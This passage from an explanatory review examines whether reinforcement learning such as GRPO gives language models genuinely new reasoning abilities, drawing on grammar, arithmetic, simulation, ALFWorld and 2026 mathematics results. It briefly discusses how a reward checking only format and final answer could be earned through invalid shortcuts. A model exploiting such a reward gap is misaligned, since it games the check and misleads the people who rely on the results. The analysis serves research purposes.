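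The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so a model could have earned it with shortcuts based on made-up rules. The researchers compared every step with the grammar and found that GRPO increasingly favoured valid shortcuts. Merged rules began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single-rule steps after about 12,500. By the end, the model was mostly reusing shortcuts it had found earlier.

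Filtering and fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid. Suppose a group of eight has two correct responses, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of them and in five of the six wrong ones. Under GRPO, the advantages of the responses containing it add up to

1.73 − 5 × 0.58 = −1.17

so training makes the shortcut less likely. Filtering throws away the five failures and trains on the one success, invalid step included.

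This is unusually clear evidence that training created a procedure the model had not used before. However, the starting model failed on these problems because of the token limit, and with a higher limit it might have solved some of them by a longer method. Abdulsalam and colleagues also tested an ordinary pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logical circuits. After GRPO, it found within 16 attempts compressed solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training. The shortcuts worked with new variables, and the model also used a type of shortcut that training had never required.

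### The edge of competence

If a model needs some skill to begin with, the useful range of training problems may be narrow. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) measured that range in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that required two to ten arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO to problems of varying difficulty and counted a solution as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right.

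On problems with two to ten operations, GRPO raised pass@1 but not pass@128. The starting model already solved nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had almost no room to rise and cannot show whether training added new ability.

Problems with 11 to 14 operations were just beyond the pretraining range, but the model solved some of them within 128 attempts. Training on these problems raised pass@128 at that level and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the starting model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training on familiar problems, or on those with 17 to 20 operations, did not give the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence" and suggest finding it again as the model improves.

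This could reconcile the positive results with those of Yue and colleagues, who tested mathematics and programming problems that resemble much of what models see in pretraining. It also fits the string experiment, where practice on pairs led to success at greater depths. It can't explain every loss of coverage in the previous section, though, because a ceiling would account for a lack of gains but not for a fall below the base model.

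The small models also needed to see some of a subject in pretraining before reinforcement learning could help. In another experiment, the researchers varied how many simple problems from a second setting, such as schools instead of zoos, appeared in pretraining. With none or 0.1%, GRPO failed to transfer the model's skills to that setting, even though half of the GRPO problems came from it. With 1%, which could be about 100 million tokens out of 10 billion, the model learned to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations.

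### How far the new skills carry over

A model that has learned a procedure should be able to use it on problems unlike those it practiced on. Sun and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating containers. The training covered six basic kinds of simulation, with 1,000 problems each. A program earned a reward only if it gave the correct positions in every test. After about 200 steps of little progress, success on the training problems jumped to about 70%.

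| Test problems | Success after training |
|---|---|
| Same kinds, basic level | 70–85% |
| Same kinds, easy | 50–75% |
| Same kinds, medium | 15–50% |
| Same kinds, hard | under 10% |
| Two trained skills combined | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new motion | near zero |

Even the "easy" level was harder than the training problems. The combined problems included a moving container with gravity. The starting model almost never solved them, but the researchers didn't give it hundreds of attempts at each, so it may have been able to solve some occasionally.

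Combining two skills may be easier in programming than in mathematics. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model could merge pieces of simulation code, while a mathematics problem often requires a new idea about how two methods fit together. In earlier mathematics tests, some of the same researchers found much weaker transfer to combined skills.

The last row includes balls that start in a special position and then keep repeating the same path. Sun and colleagues say that such cases require the model to discover a new regularity. But an accurate simulator would presumably handle them without special insight, since the laws of motion are the same. Some of these failures could therefore come from errors in the programs, and those failures would be weak evidence about the model's capacity for new ideas.

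The Manufactoria puzzles show more clearly what transfers. Before the HAS puzzles, which require a factory that detects a sequence of colours, the researchers tried two kinds of practice of similar difficulty. Practice on other colour patterns led to nearly complete mastery of HAS, but practice on puzzles that treat the colours as binary digits did not. This supports the earlier suggestion that an easier problem helps when it uses the procedure the hard one needs.

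### Wider coverage from a random reward

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* that coverage can rise sharply even when the reward contains no information. A rise in pass@k, which has so far served as evidence that a model learned something from its successes, may therefore have another cause.

The researchers used ALFWorld, a text environment where an agent carries out household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin. The training task was predicting what the agent would observe after an action. In one version, a coin flip decided whether each prediction earned a reward. The researchers then tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the household tasks themselves and on a second environment, ScienceWorld.

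| Environment | Training | Failed actions | Steps spent in loops | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, with a list of valid actions | None | 63.3% | 24.7% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| | Coin flips | 19.5% | 1.9% | 30.4% | 87.2% |
| ALFWorld, without the list | None | 98.4% | 66.3% | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| | Coin flips | 55.7% | 4.7% | 14.3% | 74.1% |
| ScienceWorld, without a list | None | 85.6% | 48.2% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
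| | Coin flips | 69.1% | 46.2% | 1.3% | 16.0% |

A coin-flip reward favours no particular response on average, so any steady improvement must come from another part of the training procedure. Clipping is one possible cause, because it can treat increases and decreases in probability differently, but the experiment does not establish this.

Fewer failed actions could explain much of the gain. With the list, the untrained agent took about 29 turns per attempt but carried out only 11 actions, and after training it carried out 20. Without the list, the average rose from half an action per attempt to about 12 after training. An agent that carries out so few actions can't complete a task like heating an apple, even if it plans well, so the untrained agent's pass@64 of 1.1% without the list is weak evidence about how well it understood the task.

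The comparison between training methods also supports a link between failed actions and pass@64. In ScienceWorld, the four versions of the model rank in the same order on both measures. The match is looser in ALFWorld, where a version trained with mismatched observations had fewer failed actions than the coin-flip version (14.3% with the list) but a lower pass@64 (83.2%). The trained models also looped less and more often compared several actions before choosing one, so the drop in failed actions is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

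The failed actions include both formatting errors and actions that don't make sense in the current situation, and avoiding the second kind takes some understanding of the situation. But when the prompt lists every valid action, an agent can avoid failure by copying one from the list, and the untrained model usually didn't do that. A direct test would let the untrained agent retry each failed action without using up a turn, then measure pass@64 again.

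The effect was smaller in VisualWebArena, where an agent uses websites by viewing screenshots. Coin-flip training raised pass@64 from 34.8% to 39.8%. Che and colleagues describe this as a 14.3% gain, measured relative to the starting score.

These results make a random-reward control worth adding to any claim of expansion. The string experiment has a similar control. Reinforcement learning on single functions gave the model the same format and similar practice, but the model barely improved on combinations. For the artificial language and the word problems, the researchers had another safeguard because they could check the steps of each solution.

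### When a combination is a new ability

In the experiments with identifiable steps, the new solutions consist largely of old steps. Yuan and colleagues count combining steps as a new skill if it lets the model solve problems it previously couldn't, and they cite research on human learning that treats a composed skill as a separate skill. A pupil who can multiply and subtract, but always stops after the first operation, can't solve the pencil problem. Once the pupil learns to carry the 84 over to the subtraction, they can solve a whole class of such problems without having learned a new operation.

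Krishnamurthy and colleagues would call that an improvement in something the model could already do. The model must have produced the first correct combination itself before training could reinforce it. And if every new combination counted as a new ability, solving almost any problem for the first time would count too, because all solutions combine familiar words and operations.

That objection is strong for the two-function problems, which the string model sometimes solved at the start. It is weaker for the five-function problems, since training included no examples of that depth and the starting model almost never solved them. The solution still had some small probability from the start, but so does nearly any text, as an earlier section explained.

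*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* attributes the gains from reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks to the recombination of reusable parts. People on both sides could accept that account and still disagree about the word "new", so it is more useful to ask whether a learned combination works with parts it was not learned on. The string model's way of combining functions worked on functions it had never practised combining, and the circuit shortcuts worked with new variables. A model that had only memorised particular solutions would fail such tests. The forward-only arithmetic model, however, needed a method it had never been taught, and reinforcement learning did not supply it.

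### The mathematical results of 2026

A formal proof is also a combination of permitted steps, and mathematicians call a new one a discovery. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

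Nobody had written these solutions down, so the models could not have copied them, and lucky guessing is not a plausible explanation. The results show that trained systems can find new mathematics, but not whether that ability comes from pretraining, later training on selected text, reinforcement learning, search while working on the problem, or a combination of these. In the small models of Zhang and colleagues, splitting a fixed amount of compute between reinforcement learning and further training on harder text beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems.

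No laboratory appears to have published a matched comparison for these discoveries. Such a comparison would have to test the same model before reinforcement learning, with the same tools, checker and computing time. It would also have to report the number of attempts behind each success, since a single success could be luck.

Running the earlier version until it succeeds might take too much compute. A test that needs less would start it from successive points in the finished proof, as prefix guidance does, and record how often it finds the next important step. If it usually finds each one, reinforcement learning may mainly have made the model better at linking the steps together. If it never finds a particular step, even after thousands of attempts, researchers could examine that step for something that later training added.
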